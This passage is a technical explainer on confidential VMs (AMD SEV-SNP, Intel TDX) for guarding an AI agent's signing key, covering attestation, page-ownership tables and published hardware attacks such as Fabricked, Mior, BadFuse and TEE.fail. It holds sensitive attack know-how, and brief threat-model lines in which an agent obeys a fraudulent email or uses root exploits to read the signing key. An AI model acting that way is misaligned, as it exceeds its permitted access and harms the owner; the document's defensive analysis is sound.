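Intel's SGX protects an enclave, a region of memory inside a single process that even the operating system cannot read. An enclave would suit the signing process, which is small and needs little from the rest of the system. Larger programs are harder to protect this way because developers have to divide them and rewrite the protected part (Weerasena, Das and Mishra, *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization*, 2026).

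A confidential VM is a whole virtual machine that the hardware protects from its host. AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA take this approach. Applications run unchanged, so an agent can keep its command shell and Python libraries. Processors with SEV-SNP began shipping in early 2021, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google use them in their clouds, according to *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*.

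The details below mostly describe AMD's design. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a guide from the company Confidential.ai, the other designs differ mainly in their names and firmware interfaces.

### Launch and measurement

Suppose the owner runs the agent, the payment checker and the signing process together in one confidential VM. The hypervisor supplies an initial image with the guest's firmware, a Linux kernel, a small start-up file system and the kernel's settings. The host can read this image, so the signing key must not be in it.

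The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, installs the image page by page and computes a fingerprint of it, called the measurement. It uses SHA-384, a hash function that turns any input into 384 bits. In practice, nobody can work back from a hash to its input or find two inputs with the same hash. For each page, the Secure Processor computes

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, SHA-384(page contents), address, page type, permissions)

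The last digest is the measurement. Because each digest includes the one before it, changing a byte, moving a page or loading the pages in another order produces a different measurement. The owner can calculate the expected value in advance only if building the software twice produces exactly the same bytes, which a timestamp inside one program would prevent.

The measurement does not cover anything the VM loads from its disk later, such as the agent's runtime. A designer can close this gap by putting a hash of the disk's contents in the kernel's settings and having the kernel check every block it reads.

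### Memory encryption

The Secure Processor generates a random key for each VM and loads it into the memory controller, the hardware between the processor and the memory chips. The controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, so the data stays readable inside the processor and its caches. Each memory access carries a number that identifies the VM and selects its key, so a hypervisor that reads the signer's memory gets only encrypted data. The hardware also encrypts the VM's registers whenever the VM pauses, which the first version of SEV did not do.

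The encryption depends on the address, so the same data produces different ciphertext at different addresses. But if a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times, and a hypervisor that watches the page can learn from the repetition. Newer AMD processors can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor if the host has enabled this feature.

### Who owns each page

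Encryption alone does not stop the host from changing which data the VM sees. The VM's own page tables produce guest addresses, and the hypervisor controls a second set of tables that translates these into physical addresses.

Suppose the payment checker keeps a running total and stops approving payments at 1,000 euros a month. A hypervisor could save a copy of the encrypted page with the total on the first of the month and put it back on the twentieth. The hypervisor could not read the total, but the checker would read zero and start approving payments again.

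SEV-SNP protects a VM's memory from the host with the Reverse Map Table. The table has a 16-byte entry for every 4 KiB page, so 1 TiB of memory needs a 4 GiB table. Each entry records which VM owns the page, the guest address where the page must appear, and whether the VM has accepted it. The processor checks the entry after translating an address.

| Attack | What the hypervisor tries | What stops it |
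|---|---|---|
| Replay | Put back an old copy of a page | Only the owner of a page may write to it |
| Corruption | Overwrite a page with junk | The same rule |
| Aliasing | Make two guest addresses lead to one physical page | Each page has a single permitted guest address |
| Remapping | Make a guest address lead to a different page | The VM must accept the new page first |

Preventing remapping also takes some cooperation from the VM:

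1. Guest address A leads to physical page X. The VM has accepted X and stores its payment total there.
2. The hypervisor assigns another page, Y, to the VM at address A. The hardware always marks a new assignment as not yet accepted.
3. The hypervisor changes its own tables so that A leads to Y.
4. The VM reads from A. The owner and address in Y's entry are correct, but the VM has not accepted Y, so the processor raises an exception.
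5. The guest's kernel has already accepted a page at A, so it treats the exception as an attack and shuts down.

If the kernel accepted Y instead, the hypervisor could switch between X and Y at any time. The integrity of the VM's memory therefore depends partly on the VM's own software never accepting the same address twice.

Intel assigns this job to the TDX module, Intel software that runs in a protected processor mode. The module maintains the Secure Extended Page Tables, which translate the addresses of the VM's private memory. The hypervisor cannot edit these tables and must call the module to add or remove a page. Arm's CCA also relies on a trusted monitor. Weerasena and colleagues contrast Intel's central module with AMD's design, which divides the work between processor hardware and the Secure Processor.

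### Attestation and the release of secrets

At this point the VM is running but holds no secrets. The owner cannot tell whether the host switched the protection on until attestation provides evidence. The owner keeps the secrets on a key server, a machine elsewhere that the owner trusts.

1. The key server sends the VM a random number.
2. The VM creates a key pair for an encrypted connection. It then asks the Secure Processor for a report and supplies a hash of its public key and the random number. The report has 64 bytes for such data.
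3. The Secure Processor adds the measurement, the firmware versions and the VM's settings, and signs the report.
4. The key server checks the signature and the 64 bytes, compares the measurement with the expected value, and makes sure that debugging is off and the firmware is recent enough.
5. If everything matches, the key server sends the disk password and the signing key over the encrypted connection.

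A valid signature shows only that genuine AMD hardware produced the report. An attacker can rent such hardware and run a different program on it, so the key server must also check the measurement. The random number rules out an old report, and the hash of the public key ties the connection to the VM that the report describes.

The host could still start a modified image and let it run until somebody asks for a report. To prevent this, the owner can sign the expected measurement and supply it before the launch. If the image does not match, the Secure Processor does not complete the launch.

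### A different key for each firmware version

The key server must also be able to verify the reported firmware version. In the first versions of SEV, each chip had one fixed signing key. An attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, extract the key and sign reports with any version number. Later updates did not help because the key stayed the same. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019) concluded that software alone could not fix this on AMD's first generation of EPYC server processors, and proposed an attestation design that could recover from a leaked key.

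SEV-SNP signs reports with a key that depends on the firmware version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how the EPYC generation known as Milan derives it. Each chip contains a secret root seed, s. Start-up code that nobody can change after manufacture reads the version number v of the next piece of firmware, a number from 0 to 255, and computes

seed(v) = H^(255 − v)(s)

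where H is a hash function and the exponent is the number of times the code applies it. Version 20 receives the result of 235 hashes and version 21 the result of 234. The start-up code then locks the root seed away before it hands over control.

Newer firmware can compute older seeds, since hashing the seed for version 21 once gives the seed for version 20. Computing a newer seed from an older one would require reversing the hash. An attacker who takes over version 20 can therefore forge reports for version 20 and everything before it, but not for version 21. A key server that requires version 21 or later rejects these forgeries. After an update, the machine can still compute the older seed and keep signing with the previous key until the owner has a certificate for the new one.

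The chip repeats the calculation for each of the three pieces of code that have version numbers: the Secure Processor's boot loader, its SEV firmware and the main processor's microcode, which controls how the processor carries out some instructions. Before moving to the next piece, the chip adds a block of zeros to the front of the seed and hashes it again to keep the chains separate. The final key depends on all three versions.

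AMD certifies these keys. Its root key signs an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for one chip and one combination of versions. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), a certificate lasts seven years and customers can request one for any permitted version number. Unless AMD revokes it, a certificate for flawed firmware can remain valid long after AMD publishes a fix, so the owner has to set the minimum version.

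Cloud providers can also sign reports with a key that AMD issues to them. This key's certificate does not identify the chip. According to AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP*, Amazon's cloud uses this kind of key on machines that several customers share.

The hash chain is secure only if the root seed stays secret, and Shen and Qin extracted that seed from Milan processors using software alone.

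### The trusted base that remains

For the property "the signing key never leaks", the TCB of this confidential VM contains at least the following parts.

| Part | Who is responsible | What could happen if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and memory controller | AMD | The host could read the key from memory |
| Secure Processor firmware and microcode | AMD | An attacker could obtain the VM's memory key or sign false reports |
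| Root keys and certificate service | AMD | A fake machine could pass attestation |
| Physical security of the server | Cloud provider | Somebody could tamper with the running hardware |
| Guest firmware and Linux kernel | Owner and Linux developers | The agent could read the signer's memory |
| Signing process and its libraries | Owner | The key could appear in a reply or a log |
| Key server and its list of expected measurements | Owner | The key could go to the wrong machine |

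The owner no longer has to trust the hypervisor, the host's operating system or the provider's management software, which is a gain because the owner could never inspect them. But the owner still has to trust the same Linux kernel inside the VM. If the agent uses one of the root exploits that OpenAI's audit found, it can read the signing key. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this because the agent and the signer share a VM and its memory encryption key.

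This TCB can therefore have many more lines of code than that of an seL4 system, which might consist of a kernel of 10,000 to 12,000 lines, the signer and a few small services. The comparison only holds if the owner also controls the machine running seL4. On a rented server without a TEE, the seL4 system's TCB would include the provider's whole hypervisor. The AMD parts are also hard to count or inspect, because much of the Secure Processor is proprietary.

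A designer can shrink the trusted software by putting the signer in a separate confidential VM with a much smaller kernel. SEV-SNP also offers four privilege levels inside one VM, and a small service module at the top level can keep its memory out of reach of the guest's Linux kernel. COCONUT, one such module written in Rust, can provide a virtual security chip that stores keys. An agent that took over Linux could still request signatures from such a module, but could not read the key.

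Some providers also enlarge the TCB by inserting a paravisor, a layer inside the VM that handles SEV-SNP for an older operating system. Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, note that customers need the paravisor's source code to calculate the expected measurement, and that Microsoft's Azure paravisor was not always open source. If the owner allows the VM to move between servers, the program that manages the move also becomes part of the TCB.

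### What the host can still do

The host can refuse to run the VM, deny it memory or cut off its network connection. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) describes the cloud provider as trusted for availability but not for confidentiality or integrity. An owner who needs the agent to keep working has to rent a second machine, preferably from a different provider.

The host also supplies much of the VM's input. The hypervisor normally reports the processor's features to the guest. AMD gives the example of a hypervisor that understates how much space the processor needs to save its registers. The guest then reserves too little memory, and the processor writes past the end of it. SEV-SNP can have the Secure Processor check this information, but no hardware can verify that a network packet or a disk block is genuine. The guest has to protect those with encryption and treat whatever arrives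 as potentially hostile.

The Reverse Map Table protects the payment total in memory, but not on disk. Suppose the checker also saves the total to an encrypted disk so that it survives a restart. The host can stop the VM, replace the disk with last month's copy and start the VM again. The measurement is still correct, so the key server releases the password, and ordinary disk encryption does not reveal that the data is old. One solution is to keep the total on the owner's key server.

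The host can observe how long operations take and which pages the VM uses. AMD advises developers to write cryptographic code so that these patterns do not reveal secrets. The next section describes attacks that use such information.

Attestation identifies the software in a guest but does not establish its quality. A guest with a vulnerable kernel can still get a valid report, and an attacker can take over a guest after the report is issued. A fraudulent email reaches the agent through the same encrypted connection as genuine mail, and if the model follows the email's instructions, the TEE protects the resulting actions from the host as it would any others.

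### Running the model on a GPU

An agent that uses its own language model usually needs a graphics processor (GPU), and the owner's mail has to pass through it. SEV-SNP treats attached devices as untrusted, so the IOMMU also checks the Reverse Map Table and blocks them from the VM's private pages. To send data to a device, the VM copies it to a shared page, which the hypervisor can also read. The VM therefore has to encrypt the data first, and the GPU needs a confidential mode, like that of NVIDIA's H100, to decrypt it.

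A newer AMD feature, Trusted I/O, avoids the extra copy. The device first proves its identity to the VM and reports which firmware it runs. If the VM accepts the device, the hardware encrypts the link between them, and the IOMMU lets the device read and write the VM's private memory directly. The server, the device and the VM's software must all support the feature.

With either method, the TCB for keeping the mail secret grows to include the GPU, its firmware, its driver and its maker's signing keys. The key server has to check evidence about both the GPU and the processor. If the agent instead sends its prompts to a model at another company, they are protected only until that company decrypts them, unless its machines also provide attestation.

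*Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* cites AMD figures showing slowdowns of about 4% on a standard set of processor benchmarks and about 2% each on Java and financial calculations. None of these tests used a GPU, which mainly adds the work of encrypting and copying data sent between it and the VM. A model with 70 billion parameters of two bytes each has 140 GB of weights, but these are transferred only once, when the model loads. A long email thread of 10,000 tokens is roughly 40 KB of text. The delay for each request should therefore be small if the model fits in the GPU's memory, and larger if the system keeps moving parts of the model in and out.

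### What has been formally verified

Weerasena and colleagues, one of whom works at AMD, built a formal model of SEV from AMD's specification and used automated tools to check its confidentiality, integrity and availability properties. The model starts from the first version of SEV and adds features from later ones, including encrypted registers and page acceptance, but leaves out Trusted I/O. A malicious hypervisor can always stop the VM, so the availability property cannot guarantee that the VM will run.

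This is much weaker evidence than the seL4 proofs, because it concerns a simplified description of the design and not the code that runs. If AMD's firmware or circuits depart from the specification, the result does not apply to the chip. The attack on Milan exploited a flaw in the start-up code and missing write protection on the circuits that store permanent settings, and a model this simplified would not show either.

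Intel's and Arm's designs do more of the work in software, which is easier to verify than a chip. Researchers from Columbia University and Arm verified an early version of CCA's monitor in 2022. For TDX, Weerasena and colleagues list a formal check of the VM's life cycle and a formal description of attestation. They also describe Google's security review of TDX, which used code analysis instead of proof. The review identified 81 possible routes of attack and confirmed 10 security flaws.

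## Attacks that need only control of the host's software

A cloud provider controls the hypervisor on its servers and the motherboard firmware (also called the BIOS or UEFI) that starts them. An intruder who takes over a server may also control both. AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP treats both as hostile, so an attack that needs only this control breaks a protection SEV-SNP is meant to provide. Since October 2025, researchers have published several such attacks. Some let the host read the signing key in a running confidential VM, and others let it forge the report that the owner's key server checks before releasing the key.

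### Faults in setting up the page-ownership table

The Reverse Map Table stops the hypervisor from writing to a VM's pages. The table is stored in ordinary memory, and its own entries protect the pages that hold it. This protection starts only once the Secure Processor has filled in the table, so until then something else has to stop the hypervisor from writing to it.

*RMPocalypse* (2025) exploited incomplete protection during this interval to break all of SEV-SNP's guarantees with a single write to the table. The attack works on every AMD generation that supports SEV-SNP (Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5). Shen and Qin attribute it to a gap in coordination between the main processor cores and the Secure Processor. They report that AMD has issued updates with higher version numbers for this and similar flaws.

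A second attack changed where the Secure Processor's writes went. An AMD server processor consists of several pieces of silicon, and a network called the Infinity Fabric carries each memory request between them to a memory chip or a device. The motherboard firmware sets some of the routing rules at every start, because its maker knows which devices are connected. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, found two faults in this arrangement:

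- The motherboard firmware is supposed to ask the Secure Processor to lock the rules. Malicious firmware can leave out this request, and the Secure Processor did not check that the lock was on.
- The network applied the rules for devices to the Secure Processor's memory requests before it applied the rules for memory. It did not do this for requests from the main cores. Schlüter and colleagues could not tell whether this was a hardware bug or intended behaviour.

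Together, these faults let the host divert the writes that should have filled in the table. The table stayed full of zeros, but SEV-SNP still reported a successful start.

The hypervisor could then change a page that the Secure Processor keeps for each VM. This page contains the VM's measurement and a bit that permits debugging. If the bit is set, the hypervisor can ask the Secure Processor to decrypt the VM's memory. The page is encrypted, but only the Reverse Map Table prevents the hypervisor from overwriting it. An attacker cannot choose what the altered data will decrypt to, but each attempt has an even chance of setting the debug bit. In 1,006 experiments, the attack took 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds on average.

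The agent's VM would not detect the attack, because it would already have passed attestation. The host could read the signing key or reset the payment checker's monthly total. Schlüter and colleagues also replaced the measurement of a malicious VM with that of a harmless one, and succeeded every time. A key server would have received the expected measurement and sent its secrets to the attacker's program.

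Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the team confirmed the attack on Zen 5 and that AMD also updated the firmware for Zen 3 and Zen 4. AMD released the main fixes in November and December 2025, before the attack became public in April 2026. Owners can check for the fixes by comparing the firmware version in a machine's attestation report with the minimum listed in AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, such as 28 for the EPYC 9004 series and 5 for the newer 9005 series. A key server that enforces these minimums will reject machines without the fix.

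*Mior* (2026) broke the set-up of the table again, with a different flaw. The attackers redirected the Secure Processor's reads and writes to a device they controlled. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) explains that the team used a graphics card because it believed that the Secure Processor reads back the values it writes to check them. The card could return the right values, so start-up finished without errors while part of the real table remained unset.

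The team switched on debugging for a protected VM and read and wrote its memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, it made a malicious VM attest as a harmless one. Both attacks worked with ciphertext hiding on, the option that stops the hypervisor from reading the VM's memory even in encrypted form. The team tested one Zen 5 processor, an EPYC 9135. It considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but had no suitable machine to test them on.

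Mior needs control of the hypervisor and the motherboard firmware. The server must also have a device such as a graphics card, as servers that run their own language models usually do. AMD's fix for the SEV firmware is dated 12 August 2026, but when the attack became public in November, AMD still didn't plan to give server makers the full platform update until December.

Some motherboards accept only firmware signed by their maker, which would make Fabricked and Mior harder for an intruder who controls only the hypervisor. This check would not stop a dishonest cloud provider. Schlüter and colleagues note that cloud providers often have custom motherboards, and that AMD's threat model also treats the motherboard's maker as untrusted.

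*STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes another attack, which does not depend on the start-up process. A malicious hypervisor changes a setting so that the Secure Processor no longer reads recent data from the main cores' caches. According to AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, the Secure Processor could then copy an out-of-date version of a page from the memory chips and lose the VM's latest changes. Schlüter and Shinde used this to read and write memory in a VM that had passed attestation.

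### How researchers extracted the root seed

Fabricked and Mior forged reports by giving the Secure Processor false data to sign. An attacker who has the signing key can forge reports without the Secure Processor. Shen and Qin showed how to get that key from an EPYC 7413, a processor from Milan, the first SEV-SNP generation, using two attacks in sequence. Neither attack required physical access.

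The first, MilanLaunchy, runs the attacker's code on the Secure Processor. AMD encrypted and signed the early Milan firmware, but the signature covered only the encrypted version. If an attacker changes the decryption key, the signature remains valid even though the firmware decrypts into different code. Milan checks the decryption key, but it does so using a secret shared by every Milan processor. Zen 4 and Zen 5 also check a hash of the decrypted code, which prevents this attack.

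The second attack, BadFuse, uses that code to extract the root seed. The seed is stored in fuses, circuits that can permanently change from 0 to 1. The chip blocks software from reading these fuses after the first stage of start-up, but it did not block writing to them. Shen and Qin found two ways to exploit this.

One way was to write the fingerprint of their own public key into other fuses, so that the chip accepted firmware they had signed. They could then label their firmware version 255, which receives the root seed itself in the hash chain. The other way was to try to change bits of the seed and see whether the resulting key changed. An error check could have limited this, but AMD had left it switched off.

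### Why a patch cannot restore trust in these chips

AMD first dealt with the MilanLaunchy flaw in 2021, when it stopped distributing encrypted firmware and raised the version number. But the start-up code in a Milan processor is permanent and still accepts the old firmware, so a malicious host can always reinstall it. The 2021 fix still worked, because a key server can require a newer version, and code running on the old version could not compute the newer version's key.

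An attacker with the root seed can compute the key for every version, including versions that AMD has not released. Raising the required version no longer helps, because a forged report can contain any version number. A firmware update cannot replace the seed. The attacker could forge the report on an ordinary computer with no memory encryption, include the expected measurement, and receive the signing key.

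AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first attack as a legacy attack that is not possible on current firmware. AMD also told Shen and Qin in April 2026 that BadFuse required no action, because an attacker must first use MilanLaunchy, which exploits an already public vulnerability.

This reply leaves out the host's ability to choose which firmware the machine runs. The old vulnerability was tolerable only while its damage was limited to old versions, and BadFuse removes that limit. An owner who wants protection from a malicious host should therefore have the key server refuse Milan processors, which AMD sells as the EPYC 7003 series. Shen and Qin demonstrated the full attack only on Milan, so their result does not show that newer generations have the same problem.

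Another flaw, in how AMD processors verify microcode updates, let a host's administrator load malicious microcode and break the protection of a VM. AMD rated the flaw as high severity and released a fix, and a VM can confirm through its attestation report that the fix is installed. That check is reliable only while the keys used to sign the report are secret.

### Leaks through the cache and the encryption

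A host that cannot read a VM's memory may still infer its contents. The most direct recent example is *SKYFALL*, which became public in the same week as Mior. To save time, the cache in an AMD core uses a short hash of the address to predict where data is stored. Different addresses can have the same hash, so the core may briefly select somebody else's data before the full check shows the mistake. Earlier attacks had used this to leak data through timing. *SKYFALL* shows that the processor also computes these hashes for the physical addresses it uses when handling protected data.

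The Hacker News reports that a hypervisor could deliberately make a VM fail to start, leaving part of the VM's saved state in the cache without the usual clean-up. Researchers from ETH Zurich and Google recovered register values and a disk-encryption key from this leftover state on AMD server processors. To get the key, they changed the test VM's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. A real host could not make that change without altering the VM's measurement, but the researchers say the host could reach the same moment by single-stepping. AMD's microcode fix is dated 12 August 2026, and AMD planned to give server makers the platform update in November.

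Single-stepping means interrupting the VM after every instruction. SEV-Step, a research tool from 2023, does this with a timer that the hypervisor controls. A step on its own may reveal little, but stepping lets the attacker time measurements exactly, which makes many leaks usable that would otherwise be too noisy.

The hypervisor can also exploit the repetition in encrypted memory mentioned earlier. If the signer repeatedly stores one of two values depending on a bit of the key, the hypervisor can tell which value was stored without decrypting either. Cryptographic code that always takes the same time to run does not prevent this. Schlüter and colleagues cite research that used such leaks to recover neural networks' weights and users' inputs. This would matter to an owner who runs a private model on mail.

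The hypervisor should not be able to compare data stored at different addresses, but *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) shows that it can, using a function that lets it move a VM's encrypted pages. After a move, the hypervisor can see the ciphertext of the same data at another address. Ciphertext hiding prevents this, but Milan does not have it.

PowerHooK makes the processor repeat parts of a VM's work and recovers bytes of an encryption key from the machine's own power readings. AMD regards it as a new way to exploit known weaknesses and points out that it depends on access to the power-reporting interface. AMD's response is more convincing here than its response to BadFuse if the VM's owner can verify that the host has restricted the interface, because the attack can't work without those readings.

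### Interrupts at the wrong moment

An interrupt makes a processor stop what it is doing and run a piece of kernel code called a handler. The hypervisor needs to send interrupts to a VM, for example when a network packet arrives, but it can also send one when nothing has happened.

Heckler, which became public in 2024, used such interrupts to change a VM's data and the order in which its code ran. Suppose the payment checker has just compared a payment with the limit. If an unexpected handler then changes the register holding the result, the checker could approve a payment it should refuse. The memory encryption and the Reverse Map Table would still be working, but they wouldn't prevent this because the VM's own kernel made the change. SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks* reports that Heckler affected AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX.

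*WeSee* (2024) targeted an exception that AMD processors normally raise when a VM needs the hypervisor's help. The exception's handler then exchanges data with the hypervisor. The attack triggered this handler when the VM had not asked for help, which let the researchers extract encryption keys for a web server's connections, change firewall rules and open a root shell.

These attacks show that the guest's kernel needs to treat events from the hypervisor as hostile input. Linux developers originally wrote most of the event handlers for machines where the hypervisor was trusted. Shen and Qin recommend using SEV-SNP's privilege levels to let a small, more privileged module control what reaches the Linux kernel. They cite another attack in which the host used hardware description tables, which the measurement does not cover, to run code in the guest's kernel.

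A hypervisor can also interfere with a VM without an interrupt. StackWarp used an undocumented setting to shift a VM's stack pointer, which marks where a function keeps its temporary data. The attacker has to run code on the same core as the VM, using hyperthreading, which lets one core run two programs at once. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that researchers recovered a 2,048-bit RSA private key from a single faulty signature.

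AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* nevertheless rates StackWarp as low or medium severity, depending on the version of the scale. The scores reflect only the immediate effect, a shifted stack pointer, which is rated as a small loss of integrity and no loss of confidentiality. They leave out the key theft that can follow, so owners should not rely on them alone to decide how urgently to require a patch. AMD released microcode updates in July and October 2025, and the researchers advise switching off hyperthreading for VMs with especially high integrity requirements.

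### Intel TDX

Fewer attacks on Intel TDX are public. Heckler shows that unexpected interrupts can also harm TDX guests. TDX's memory encryption does not hide every trace of a VM's work. TDXRay, a study of side channels in TDX, examines what real workloads reveal through the processor's internal state, and AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) is a notice about that study. Wilke (2025), who co-created SEV-Step, tested the security of Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP in a doctoral thesis.

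Intel also treats the motherboard firmware as hostile. It uses signed code on the main cores, rather than a separate security processor, to check how that firmware has configured the machine. Schlüter and colleagues could not test whether an attack like Fabricked would work there because Intel has not published enough about its memory routing. Google's earlier review of TDX considered malicious motherboard firmware and found no weakness, though the reviewers complained about missing specifications and source code.

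AMD has published parts of its firmware and start-up code, and Schlüter and colleagues used both to find Fabricked. TDX has fewer published attacks than AMD's design, but that may be because outsiders have been less able to examine it. An owner therefore cannot conclude from the number of known attacks that TDX is safer.

### Closed firmware inside the trusted base

In RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior, the Secure Processor ran genuine firmware with a valid signature. The signature showed who had written the firmware, but not whether it handled hostile input correctly. Attestation has the same limit, since it shows only which version is running.

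These attacks also show that AMD drew the boundary of the TCB in the wrong place. AMD's threat model excludes the motherboard firmware from the TCB. But on unpatched machines, that firmware could change the routing rules on which the Reverse Map Table depended, so its failure could break the secrecy of a VM's memory. That made it part of the TCB under the usual definition. The repeated failures in setting up this one table suggest that each fix dealt with one path and left unsolved the wider problem of how the Secure Processor communicates with the rest of the chip.

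Google and AMD found several vulnerabilities in the Secure Processor's firmware before SEV-SNP's release, and another researcher found more after AMD published part of the code in 2023. AMD (2026) credits internal and third-party audits with finding the flaws in its February list, including one in an on-chip debugging interface. These discoveries should make later versions safer, but they also show that customers had been trusting code with serious errors. Customers cannot rewrite this firmware or replace it with a smaller version, as they could with a kernel.

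Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud providers have to learn about a flaw before their customers do, because the providers install the updates. In this threat model, the provider may also be the attacker, and a dishonest provider gets several months' notice of a working attack. The customer's main defence is the key server's minimum version, which the customer can only raise after AMD publishes the new version number.

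The table gives the main attacks, with the date each became public.

| Attack | Access needed | Property lost | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heckler (April 2024) | Hypervisor | Integrity and secrecy of the VM, on AMD and Intel | Guest software must control which interrupts it accepts |
| WeSee (April 2024) | Hypervisor | Integrity and secrecy of the VM | As for Heckler |
| RMPocalypse (October 2025) | Hypervisor | All guarantees | AMD firmware, released |
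| StackWarp (January 2026) | Hypervisor, with hyperthreading on | Integrity, and through it secret keys | Microcode, July and October 2025 |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | Hypervisor and motherboard firmware | Secrecy, integrity and attestation | Firmware, November and December 2025 |
| MilanLaunchy with BadFuse (May 2026) | Control of the host's firmware storage | Attestation for every firmware version on Milan | None for the extracted seed; AMD plans no action on BadFuse |
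| Mior (November 2026) | Hypervisor, motherboard firmware and a device | Secrecy, integrity and attestation | SEV firmware, August 2026; platform update planned for December |
| Skyfall (November 2026) | Hypervisor | Secrecy of registers and some memory | Microcode, August 2026; platform update planned for November |

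## Physical attacks, redirected connections and the question of where a machine stands

The host could carry out every attack described so far without opening the server. Someone who does open it can place an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module to observe or alter the data passing between them. Memory encryption is meant to make that data useless to an eavesdropper, but on current server processors it has two weaknesses, and researchers have exploited both with equipment that costs $1,000 or less.

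### Why server memory encryption is incomplete

The encryption on Intel's and AMD's servers is deterministic. For each block of memory, the processor computes

ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, data)

This causes the repetition that a hypervisor can exploit, as described earlier. An eavesdropper on the memory connection can also use it to gradually work out which ciphertext stands for which value.

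The encryption also lacks freshness, so the processor cannot check whether a block is the latest version. If an attacker puts last week's ciphertext back at its original address, it decrypts without error to last week's data.

A counter that changes with every write would solve both problems:

ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, counter, data)

If the encryption changes with every write, using a counter for each block of memory, repeated data looks different each time and old ciphertext decrypts to nonsense. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that Intel's SGX for personal computers varied its encryption in this way. The processor needs the current counter for every block, but a server with 1 TiB of memory has about 17 billion blocks of 64 bytes, far too many for their counters to fit inside the processor. If the counters are kept in ordinary memory, an attacker can restore an old counter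 along with the old data.

Designers built an integrity tree to deal with this. The processor groups the counters, computes a check value for each group, then groups those values and repeats the process until a single root remains, which it keeps on the chip. To verify a block, it follows the tree from that block up to the root. An attacker who restores everything in memory to an earlier state still cannot change the root, so the check fails.

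Each memory access can then require several more. If every node covers eight nodes below it, a tree for 96 MB has seven levels and a tree for 1 TiB has twelve. Caching the upper levels avoids many of the extra accesses, but not all. *SecDDR* (2022), a proposal for lower-overhead protection, notes that SGX protected only about 96 MB against replayed old data. Manufacturers left this protection out when they extended encryption to all of a server's memory. Sakurai adds that Intel has discontinued the SGX version for personal computers, partly because of its performance.

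### From BadRAM to TEE.fail

The table lists five attacks that exploit these weaknesses. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory, and current servers use DDR5.

| Attack | Memory | Equipment | Property lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (December 2024) | DDR4 and DDR5 | Altered memory module, about 10 dollars | Integrity and attestation on SEV-SNP |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Active interposer, under 50 dollars | Secrecy and integrity on SGX, attestation on SEV-SNP |
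| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Listening interposer, about 1,000 dollars | Secrecy on SGX, including the key that signs reports |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 | Listening interposer, under 1,000 dollars | Secrecy on TDX and SEV-SNP, attestation on TDX |
| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5 | Active interposer, 159 dollars in parts | Secrecy, integrity and attestation on TDX, with less effect on SEV-SNP |

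BadRAM and Battering RAM make two physical addresses map to the same memory cell. AMD's Reverse Map Table protects a page under its proper address, but the host can reach the same data through the second one. BadRAM does this by falsifying the size recorded on a memory module, sometimes from software alone. Intel and AMD responded with firmware that checks for duplicate addresses at start-up. Battering RAM creates the duplicate addresses after that check has finished. According to Keysight (2025), this let researchers read and write any SGX enclave's memory and falsify attestation for SEV-SNP virtual machines.

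WireTap and TEE.fail read traffic on the memory bus without altering it. Because the memory encryption is deterministic, they can recover keys from the pattern of repeated ciphertexts. AMD's ciphertext hiding doesn't help against TEE.fail, because the ciphertext is still visible on the bus. The Hacker News (2025) reports that TEE.fail extracted cryptographic keys from both TDX and SEV-SNP. On some fully updated machines, these included the secret keys used to sign attestation reports.

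Intel is more exposed to that last result because an SGX enclave signs TDX's reports, so the signing key passes through main memory, where an interposer can observe it. AMD's Secure Processor signs reports itself. Battering RAM still worked against SEV-SNP because it falsified the report's information about the VM rather than attacking the signing key.

TEE.fail also affects agents that run their own language model on a GPU. The attack uses attestation keys stolen from the processor rather than from an NVIDIA GPU. SecurityWeek explains that NVIDIA's confidential mode relies on a confidential VM to attest the machine that controls the GPU, so an attacker who can forge the VM's report can run the model with no protection while the customer sees valid evidence. The key server described earlier checks both the GPU's report and the processor's. Checking both is still necessary, but it offers little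 assurance once the processor's report is forged.

### DDRop and the two modes of TDX

DDRop makes a memory module discard a write without the processor detecting it. The old data stays in place, and the processor later reads it as current. Suppose the payment checker adds 180 euros to its monthly total and the interposer drops that write. The checker would keep using the old total and approve too much. The Reverse Map Table would not prevent this, because it blocks writes by the hypervisor, and here the attacker suppresses the checker's own write. The attacker would, however, have to identify that one write among a great many.

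*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a more reliable target, a VM's address tables. When the TDX module prepares a new page for these tables, it first fills the page with empty entries. The attack drops those writes, so the page keeps data that the attacker left there, which decrypts into table entries of the attacker's choosing. In every attempt, the attacker's own VM could then reach any physical address in the server.

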